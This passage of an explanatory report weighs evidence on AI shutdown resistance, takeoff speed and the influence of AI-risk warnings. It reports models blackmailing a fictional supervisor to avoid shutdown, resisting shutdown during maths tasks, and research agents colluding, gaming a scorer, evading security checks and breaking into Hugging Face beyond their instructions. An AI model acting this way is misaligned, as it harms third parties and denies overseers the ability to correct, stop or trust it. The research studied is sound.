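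Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that the proof assumes Thornley's machine cares about what happens after it interferes with the switch but is indifferent to the interference itself. If the machine in the example also lost half a point for interfering, blocking the switch would be worth only 0.4, and it would leave the switch alone. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who wants to eat the disgusting thing he has picked up on a walk but drops it when asked. A machine may likewise have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying switched on might help with one goal and conflict with another.

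Bostrom's side must therefore assume that a capable machine's goals will probably leave out, or give too little weight to, whatever would make it accept correction. Bostrom believes this because human wishes are hard to state. LeCun believes designers can supply what is missing. We can't settle this disagreement by reasoning about elephants or the Chinese room, because the answer depends on what training actually produces. Some evidence about that has emerged since 2025.

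### Blackmail in a fictional office

In May 2025 Anthropic published a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 read the emails of a fictional company. The model could work out from them that a supervisor was going to shut it down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Aengus Lynch and colleagues then put 16 leading models from various companies through similar tests of what they called "agentic misalignment". In some tests, the model stood to lose a goal it had been assigned, such as serving American interests. Telling the models not to endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but did not stop it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) gives the blackmail rates as 79% to 96%. That range probably covers only the worst models, because a researcher named Gomez later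 tested ten models in the same scenario and found an average rate of 39%. When Gomez also gave the models an outside channel for raising concerns, the rate fell to 1.2%.

This fits Bostrom's picture fairly well, since the models used blackmail as a means to an end and almost stopped when they had a better means. But the researchers had chosen the end. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at Britain's AI Security Institute say they think tests like these show much less than people have concluded. They compare the field with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. One chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, seemed to be making sentences until his trainer, Herb Terrace, reviewed the videotapes and found that the humans had been unknowingly prompting him.

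Summerfield and colleagues note that the blackmail researchers admitted in their supplementary material that their scenario had ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and had put the model under strong pressure. A language model can play many parts, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly is not therefore likely to be violent. They also want proper controls. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may waver between them, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. A model that wavers between finishing its work and shutting down may be doing the same thing in a more frightening scenario.

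Accounts of another much-repeated test can differ greatly from its transcripts. In July 2025 Hinton told a London audience that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server, and concluded that these systems want to survive as we do. According to Quanta Magazine, the transcripts of such a test, by Apollo Research, show that the researchers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that "nothing else matters". They had also given it an email explaining that the company was dropping that goal. The test is therefore poor evidence of a will to live. It supports Wiener's point rather well, because somebody gave the chatbot a purpose without limits and it behaved as if there were none.

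The role-play reading also has problems. Lynch and colleagues found that models blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested the effect of the story more directly, using one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They repeatedly asked it which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be worse to commit, and used the answers to build scales of importance and severity. Then they made it choose between losing a goal and committing a harm. The two scales added together predicted more than half of the variation in held-out choices. The more important the goal and the milder the harm, the more likely the model was to choose the harm. Putting the choice in a fictional story made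 the model more likely to refuse, the opposite of what one would expect if the story were causing the bad behaviour.

They also show why a low rate of harm can be misleading. The rate is the share of runs in which the model reaches a decision, multiplied by the share of those decisions that are harmful. A model that chooses harm in half of its decisions has a rate of 10% if it reaches the decision in 20% of runs and 50% if it always does, though it is equally scrupulous in both cases. In their most realistic set-up, where the model had to find the facts in a mailbox, the rate was low mostly because many runs never reached the decision. All these results come from a single model that was well behind the leaders by 2026, so they need repeating.

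Even if the models were only acting, they could do harm if they had real tools instead of props. Mitchell, who thinks talk of survival instincts is magical thinking, says that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic things while role-playing.

Two of the results don't fit anyone's account well. Models sometimes blackmailed people even when the replacement had the same goals, although Bostrom's machine has little reason to resist a successor that will do the same work. Gomez also found that two models used sensitive information to pressure people when nothing threatened the models' goals or autonomy. Hryszko suggests that training rewards a model both for pleasing users and for suspecting them, so it normally flatters people and coerces them when flattery fails. In 3,000 trials with four models, he changed only how the instructions described the relationship between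 the model and the people around it. Coercion by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. The other models coerced people too rarely for a comparison.

This experiment comes closest to Čapek, whose Helena hoped that kinder treatment would prevent a revolt, but the resemblance is not very close. The result shows that the description of a relationship affects what a model writes, as one would expect of a system trained on human writing. Such a system may have learned the pattern from stories and does not need to feel wronged to reproduce it.

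### Asking a model to switch itself off

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown without a workplace scenario, in a study that Thorstad describes. They gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

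Those figures are less alarming than they seem, because the models had instructions to finish the list and no reason to think anything else was at stake. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they explained that the shutdown mattered more than the current task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67%. It dropped to 2% only when they told the model to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

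Researchers at Google DeepMind then gave three leading models even clearer instructions. They told the models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was about to be wiped out and replaced by a more capable one. Radius's heart fluttered when Gall threatened him with the stamping mill. If these models had a similar fear of death, that explanation should have made them resist more.

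The results look more like a conflict between two instructions, which is Wiener's subject, than like self-preservation. Thorstad adds that the resistance would have caused no harm, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from one model. He is right that the study is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. But it took several attempts to find wording that worked on Grok 4, and Wiener worried that people might discover the right instruction only when it was too late to give it.

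### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It started tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that work by themselves over many steps) and gave each one a program to break into through a particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but hundreds of them worked together and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

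Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the third works for the research group Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI and were not paid for the assessment, though OpenAI could remove confidential material. By their count, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

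Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into by the intended route. Agents stuck on one of these looked for a way to cheat, and thought data held at Hugging Face might reveal how the automatic scorer worked. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. In their written reasoning, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in gaining credentials or infrastructure that all the agents could use, and 21 in helping the other agents. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%. The agents already had answers that would have earned full marks, but they did not submit them because they expected a check that OpenAI was not running.

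Wiener's account fits the incident best. OpenAI wanted to know how well the agents could hack, the agents pursued a passing score, and people discovered the difference afterwards. Bostrom's fits in part, because the agents collected access they didn't immediately need in case it helped. LeCun is right that there was no drive to dominate anyone. But he and Zador also expected robots to remain under our command, and these agents went well beyond their instructions. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

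The investigators found little sign of Bostrom's treacherous turn. The agents tried hard to fool the automatic scorer and get past security checks, but showed only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. No agent warned a person, and only three to six seem to have considered it. Ethical scruples occasionally changed what an agent did. One declined to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to his data because it considered this manipulation.

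The agents' generosity to one another is the strangest part, and it does not fit the warnings of Čapek, Hawking or Bostrom. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. A machine that cared only about its own score would have let another agent volunteer. Čapek's Robots also organise among themselves, but hatred of people unites them. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and this may fully explain their generosity. Whether it does was outside the scope the investigators had agreed with OpenAI.

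Human error explains much of this. People set impossible tasks, failed to keep the agents apart, and switched off some safeguards so that the test would work. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that the investigators call "highly persistent" and that OpenAI never intended to release. But people in a hurry should be expected to make such mistakes, and a machine that is safe only when nobody makes them is not very safe. The role-play reading is also hard to apply, because the agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

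The findings about motive are less certain than those about conduct. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them, and they did not carefully check its count of motives. Summerfield and colleagues had also warned in 2025 that researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning shows what produced its behaviour. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators nevertheless calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

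### What would settle it

Researchers can test whether machines resist correction without knowing whether a machine could have real malice in Searle's sense, which no experiment will settle. They could repeat the same test many times, changing one thing at a time. If models protect themselves more when their goal matters more, and stop when a successor will pursue the same goal, Bostrom has the mechanism right. If they protect themselves whatever their goal, and even without one, they have something more like the drive that LeCun says nobody has built. If they resist only when their instructions are muddled or tell them to succeed at all costs, the remedy is Wiener's, which is for people to be much more careful about what they ask for.

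The other half of the dispute is about training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour in the July attack, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. This could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company's systems. If developers removed the reward, retrained the model and it then stopped when its task proved impossible, that would be good evidence for LeCun's view that we can set a machine's goals. The evidence would be stronger if the same method kept working on more capable models.

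That would not quite be proof, because a model that could recognise a test might stop only when it detected one. To rule this out, researchers would have to identify the model's goals by examining its internal workings, without relying on its behaviour or what it writes about itself.

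## Would it come as a sudden takeover or as gradual dependence?

Researchers need time to work out what goals a machine has, and the people who warned about machines disagreed about how much time there would be. Good, Hawking and Bostrom expected machines to improve themselves so quickly that people might fall far behind before they could react. Butler expected people to hand over control gradually.

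*R.U.R.* depicts both gradual dependence and a sudden takeover. The revolt is quick, but it follows ten years in which people hand the Robots their work and weapons and lose most of their sense of purpose.

People would have to find a remedy before a sudden takeover, because they would have no time to find one afterwards. Gradual dependence would leave them plenty of time, but there might never be a day when anyone had a good enough reason to stop.

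### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to this part of his book, lists three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, and used a simple equation to explain what the speed depends on:

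rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the machine more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the machine more intelligent. At first people supply the effort, but Bostrom expects the machine to supply most of it eventually, so the effort would grow as the machine became more intelligent.

Suppose intelligence, *I*, starts at 1, effort always equals *I*, and time, *t*, is in years. The result then depends on whether and how the difficulty changes.

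- If difficulty stays at 1, the rate of change is *I*, so *I* = e^*t*. Growth is exponential, and intelligence doubles about every eight months.
- If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate is *I* ÷ *I* = 1, so *I* = 1 + *t*. Growth is linear. The machine keeps improving, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.
- If difficulty falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the rate is *I* ÷ (1/*I*) = *I*², so *I* = 1/(1 − *t*). The formula runs to infinity after exactly one year.

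| Time | Difficulty rises | Difficulty is constant | Difficulty falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 11 months | 1.9 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 3 years | 4 | 20 | no value |

The equation shows that self-improvement alone does not produce an explosion, since all three machines improve themselves but one does so only slowly. The table also suggests that people might not recognise an explosion early on. After six months the three machines are still fairly close in intelligence, and nobody can measure intelligence precisely enough to be sure which machine they have.

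The equation cannot show which case is real. Nobody can measure recalcitrance in advance, and calculating it afterwards, by dividing effort by progress, makes the equation fit whatever happened. Intelligence is also not a single quantity, and no machine could have an infinite amount of it. One of Bostrom's examples reaches infinity after 18 months, but he says that improvement would really become harder as the machine approached the physical limits of computing, if not sooner. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom called the equations "intended for illustration only".

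Bostrom did offer some reasons to expect that improving a machine's intelligence would be easy. For instance, a human-level machine that read very fast could learn a great deal as soon as it had access to the internet. This was a reasonable idea in 2014, but developers now train their systems on much of the internet long before they match people at everything. Because that gain comes early, it can't also cause a sudden jump later.

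### Hanson's objection

The equation describes one machine and leaves out the rest of the world. Robin Hanson, an American economist, thinks the case for a sudden takeover fails because of this omission. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, calls him one of the best-informed critics of a "local" explosion, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources makes one big discovery and its machine quickly overtakes everyone else.

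Hanson set out his objection when *Superintelligence* appeared. He regards intelligence as an average of many abilities, each with its own specialised parts. Improving it means improving thousands of those parts, and people all over the world are already working on this. A team that finds a better part usually sells it rather than keeping it secret, because the income pays for more research. Others can then build on it. Better software may well help people write better software, but it helps the team's rivals nearly as much. To take over the world, one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and Hanson sees no reason why it could.

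He compares Bostrom's reader to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. Such a person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to make the town bow to him. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

Hanson's view of intelligence as a collection of separate parts has held up poorly. In nine years of working in AI, he had never seen choosing one reasonable design over another make a huge difference. Developers have since used one general design, trained on enormous amounts of text, to improve translation, programming and much else at once. His point about rivals has held up better, because several companies are building similar systems and each can copy much of what the others do.

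Secrecy weakens that point somewhat. An AI company can use its best model for its own research for months before selling it, so its rivals do not benefit equally. That could give the company a useful lead, but a few months would not be enough to rule the world. The company would have to keep extending its lead before Bostrom's scenario could follow.

Hanson expects change to be fast. Based on earlier shifts in economic growth, he thinks the move to an economy dominated by AI will take about a decade, and that another, even faster shift could follow a year or two later. He thinks a decade is long enough for ordinary testing to reveal any problem with the machines' goals. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks why the trend should continue, which is a fair question because there have been very few such shifts. A treacherous turn would also defeat ordinary testing, however many years the testing went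 on.

### Losing control without a takeover

Even if Hanson is right, anyone who shares Butler's worry has little reason to feel reassured. Thousands of firms improving their machines together, with none far ahead, is the kind of world Butler worried about in the *Erewhon* treatise.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the modern version of this argument. It claims that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government through AI progress in small steps, without any sudden leap in what machines can do and without any machine turning hostile. Roughly, the reasoning is:

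1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI will increasingly do these jobs better or more cheaply.
3. Firms and countries that keep people in the jobs will lose to those that do not.
4. As institutions need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to insist.
5. Losses in one area will speed up losses in another, as when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.
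6. People may therefore end up unable to change course, even though they agreed to every step.

The first premise is the most interesting addition to Butler. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and on soldiers who might refuse to shoot has to keep both groups reasonably content. If it had Robot soldiers and income from automated factories, it would no longer have to. It might still treat its citizens well, out of decency or because the law requires it, but they would have lost their strongest means of making it do so.

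The sixth step follows less easily. If machines obey their owners, humanity as a whole has not lost control, though most people may have lost theirs to a few owners. The argument works only if competition also forces the owners to leave their decisions to machines. That is plausible in a stock market, where a trader who stops to think loses money, but less so for a government that has no close rival or can reach an agreement with its rivals.

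People might also fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose their power. Butler and Čapek did not assume this. The Erewhonians destroy their machines and fight civil wars over them, and American workers smash Robots in *R.U.R.* The workers lose because the Robots get guns, which suggests that people would do better to resist while institutions still need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* also proposes remedies, including measuring human influence, regulation and agreements between countries, all of which are much easier to use while people still have some influence.

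### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Researchers can now use data as well as equations to study whether machines help to build better machines. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It adds that no AI can yet design and build its own successor, and that such a system is not inevitable. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a programmer can write a great deal of code without discovering anything.

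Anthropic's safety policy uses a better measure. One of its thresholds is met when the company makes two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and AI, rather than more staff or computers, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. In August 2026 the company reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought AI had helped sustain the faster pace.

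That finding did not last long. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. In the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the company's report. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, although it had not observed a doubling in its current models.

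METR had meanwhile spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but called this figure uncertain. People still ran the research, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions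 to the most important stages of training by itself.

This is the best outside evidence so far, but it has two large weaknesses. First, the result depends on which models METR counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Second, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that publishing it might show others how to go faster. He may well be right, but other researchers cannot check the conclusion without that evidence.

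Anthropic staff using the best internal model gave a much larger figure. They estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. People are not good judges of their own productivity, but the two figures could both be roughly right. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and researchers spend half of that waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI makes the researchers 12 times as fast and the computers no faster, the project takes 50 days plus about 4, so the work goes 1.85 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck of this kind for the next year, so the example may not describe Anthropic. The newest model may also be too recent for its effects to show up in the scores.

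### Fast progress and runaway progress

AI progress can double in speed without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when nobody adds more researchers or computing power. For that to happen, AI's contribution to AI research must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch index to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and they roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared.

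*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same condition with a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic. As a rough illustration, take 9% divided by 15%, or 0.6, and suppose that each improvement leads to another one 0.6 times as large. One improvement then produces a total of

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 2.5.

In this example AI multiplies people's progress by two and a half, but the effect dies away if people stop adding improvements of their own. If the feedback number were above 1, the total would have no limit. Turing drew the same distinction when he compared a mind to an atomic pile below or above its critical size. Progress can therefore double even when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. A system can also pass the critical point before anyone notices it speeding up, so the lack of a visible speedup doesn't rule out self-sustaining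 feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the 9% has been rising and could pass 15% soon. They published in September, before METR's assessment, and the staff estimates in that assessment suggest a further rise. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends almost entirely on the assumption of compounding. One comparison between two periods cannot show whether the pace has settled at double or is still climbing, just as six months of data could not distinguish between the three machines in the table.

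A runaway improvement in AI research might also stay narrow. Models improve most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. A machine could become excellent at these tasks without getting much better at persuading a government or running a supply chain, and it would need broader abilities like these to take over.

### Observations that would favour each picture

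The case for a sudden takeover would be stronger if progress kept accelerating at a company that had stopped adding people and computers. No leading company is likely to stop adding either, so researchers would have to estimate their separate effects from internal data of the kind Anthropic removed. Bostrom's case would also be stronger if one company's lead grew faster than its rivals could copy its work. Hanson would look right if the leading companies all sped up but stayed close together.

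Deliberate delays could slow even runaway self-improvement. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve later ones, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Ten generations of models, each helping to build the next, would then take at least 140 days. That rules out a takeoff in minutes or days at any company that follows the rule, though a rival that ignored it could still go faster.

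Gradual dependence would show when people tried to take work back from machines. A hospital could run for a month without its AI systems, or a ministry could ask its officials to explain decisions they had approved on a machine's advice. If they managed despite some complaints, they would still be in control. Butler's warning would already apply to them if they could not manage, or if nobody dared to try for fear of being overtaken by competitors. By this test, AI companies can still stop some of their work, since Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

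The two could also happen together, with gradual dependence inside the laboratories making a sudden takeoff harder to stop. Zinner reports that as Anthropic uses Claude for more of its research, the company warns investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people would find them difficult to understand and control. Researchers who had stopped following the work would struggle to notice that it was speeding up, and might not know how to continue without the machines if they switched them off.

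## What the warnings changed in research, funding and policy

Amodei's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones is the kind of step people had been demanding from AI companies for years, but that does not show that he took it because of their demands. In June 2014, for example, the businessman Elon Musk told the television channel CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, partly to keep an eye on it. *Superintelligence* came out the following month and Hawking spoke to the BBC in December, so probably neither started Musk worrying.

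There is better evidence of influence when someone changed what they funded, built or regulated and said at the time that a warning was the reason. Such cases exist, but there are fewer than one might expect given how famous the warnings are.

### What Bostrom's book can take credit for

British universities periodically have to show that their research has made a difference outside academia, and some of their government funding depends on the result. Oxford submitted Bostrom's work in a case study titled *AI*, which covers 2014 to 2020. Oxford wrote the study to claim credit, so it had a strong incentive to describe the work's impact favourably.

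The book sold more than 250,000 copies and appeared in 31 languages, which is remarkable for a difficult work of philosophy. Oxford also says it reached over seven million people. That figure seems to combine the views of Bostrom's TED talk on TED's site (4.8 million) and on YouTube (2.2 million). Those totals include repeat and partial viewings, and most viewers probably never read the book.

Oxford's claims about policy are weaker. A researcher from Bostrom's institute testified to a House of Commons committee in March 2016, and the committee recommended a standing commission on AI. Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee in October 2017, and that committee recommended more funding for doctoral students in AI. It also wanted applicants for research grants to show that they had thought about misuse. Both committees heard many other witnesses. More doctoral students would also probably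 help people build superintelligence sooner, so they are a strange result to credit to a book about its dangers.

The evidence about funding is much better. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that a Facebook co-founder helped set up, committed about $115 million from 2015 onwards to projects on the risks of advanced AI. When it explained this choice, it recommended *Superintelligence* and cited Bostrom throughout. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, had published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the risk, and the University of Oxford notes that he named *Superintelligence* as one of his reasons. He is a good witness because he had put his earlier doubts in writing and had no need to please Oxford. An email in which one of his staff praises Bostrom's institute as an "invaluable pioneer" is weaker evidence,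 because Oxford presumably asked for it.

The warnings also gave researchers specific problems to work on. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes one that Nate Soares and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute studied. Suppose a machine has a shutdown button, and its designers must decide how highly it should value being shut down. If it values shutdown less than carrying on, it has a reason to resist. If it values shutdown more, it has a reason to make people press the button, perhaps by frightening them. If it values both equally, it has a reason to gamble, because whenever the gamble goes badly it can get itself switched off and lose nothing.

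In 2016, Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied a related problem. A machine that learns by trial and error might learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward. They showed that some common learning methods do not have this fault and that others need only small changes. DeepMind, which was building advanced AI, was now paying a researcher to work on a mathematical version of the rabbi of Chełm's difficulty with his golem.

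Bostrom's influence may also have narrowed the research. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, criticises this literature for treating a hostile machine as a technical failure and taking the surrounding economy for granted. He argues that competition between firms could produce machines devoted to growth even if every programmer set the goal correctly. Butler and Čapek would have recognised this worry, but researchers were slower to develop it than the paperclip scenario.

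Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that people needed to be "super careful with AI". The University of Oxford quotes this endorsement but leaves out his next remark, that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

The Future of Life Institute, a new American organisation that Tegmark had helped found, held its first conference in Puerto Rico over the first weekend of 2015. Hawking and Musk sat on its scientific advisory board. The institute circulated an open letter there and published it on 12 January with more than 150 signatures, including those of Hawking, Musk, Russell and the founders of DeepMind.

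The signatories asked for research into making AI beneficial as well as more capable. A twelve-page attachment divided the work into four parts. Verification is about whether engineers have built a system correctly, and validity is about whether they have built the right one. Security covers deliberate attacks. Control is about whether people can still fix a system they have built wrongly, the question Wiener raised in 1960.

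Tegmark wanted a letter that people on both sides could accept, and he succeeded, since Oren Etzioni signed it too. People could agree that more research would be useful without believing that superintelligence was close or dangerous. The signatures therefore show that the subject had become respectable, but not that anyone had changed their mind.

Three days after the letter appeared, Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research. That July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, and Open Philanthropy contributed more than $1 million of this. Here the warnings clearly influenced funding. Musk was already worried, but the conference gave him a list of research problems and people who wanted to work on them.

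Hawking's part in creating the Cambridge centre that he opened in 2016 is harder to assess. The £10 million came from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. His years of public support for the cause can only have helped, but opening the centre doesn't show that he did much to establish it.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied how coverage of AI had changed in the New York Times. They searched more than three million articles from January 1986 to the middle of 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and ticked from a list any hopes or fears it expressed.

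The share of articles about AI that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Fears about jobs also rose sharply. Even so, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of losing control, which Fast and Horvitz found over thirty years, or about eight a year. They also counted a fear if just one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule by hand for military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express the fear. They found a similar trend in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, which makes the rise more believable, though its exact size is unreliable.

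Coverage of AI began to rise steeply in late 2009, five years before Hawking's BBC interview and Bostrom's book. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but note that neural networks had recently begun to do well at language and perception, and that the newspaper had run a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists at Asilomar in California. The panel that met there, which Horvitz co-chaired, was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but the newspaper described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" and reported a debate about limits on research. Readers could easily have taken the story as a warning, though the scientists had mostly meant to reassure them.

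Hawking and Musk appear in the later articles, including one from 2015 that explains why they were worried. They influenced what journalists wrote about, but they did not start the rise in coverage.

Fiction is a less likely cause of the fear of losing control of AI than people often suppose. The link between AI and science fiction in the newspaper's subject keywords was strongest in the early 1990s, around the time of the second *Terminator* film, while the fear grew much later. Čapek's word has stuck, though. Stephen Cave and two colleagues at the Cambridge centre surveyed a representative sample of British adults and reported in 2019 that a quarter of them thought AI meant robots. Most of the common stories about AI worried people more than they excited them. But a survey like this can't distinguish people frightened by films from people who would have been afraid anyway and enjoy films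 that match their fears.

### Warnings or better machines?

Perhaps people became worried simply because the machines improved. Wiener, Good, Vinge and Joy all warned the public when machines could do little, and no large field of research followed. From 2012, neural networks learned to recognise images, play video games and beat champions at Go. Burden and colleagues write only that publicity for Bostrom's book "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding, and they discuss these advances immediately afterwards.

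Geoffrey Hinton's case best supports this explanation, because he heard the warning years before he acted on it. In 2015 he met Bostrom at the Royal Society in London and told a New Yorker reporter that he did not expect human-level machines before 2070. He was not confident that people would use them well, but he continued his research. In May 2023, after eight years in which the machines had changed far more than Bostrom's argument, he left Google and said that he had thought machines cleverer than people were decades away but no longer did.

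Progress in AI explains Hinton's concern much better than it explains Karnofsky's or Musk's. Karnofsky and Musk committed money to safety in 2015, when one of the most impressive systems was a program that played old Atari games. Someone who judged AI only by what it could do that year would have had little reason to spend $10 million on controlling it. The warnings seem to have persuaded a few people early, some of them very rich, while better machines persuaded many more later. By the time the others joined them, the people who worried early had set up institutes and defined the problems to work on.

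### Did the warnings start a race?

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then a prominent start-up investor, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Ten months later he helped to found OpenAI to develop advanced AI. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, was still quoting his sentence in 2026.

That May he had explained why in an email to Musk, which later came out in a lawsuit between them. He thought that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Musk has said that he backed OpenAI because Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take the danger seriously enough.

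DeepMind's founders had worried about AI too. One of them, Shane Legg, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Burden and colleagues recount that the institute began in 2000 with the mission of building safe advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers. In 2021 some of OpenAI's staff, including Amodei, left and founded Anthropic, another company building AI, largely because they wanted to put more weight on safety.

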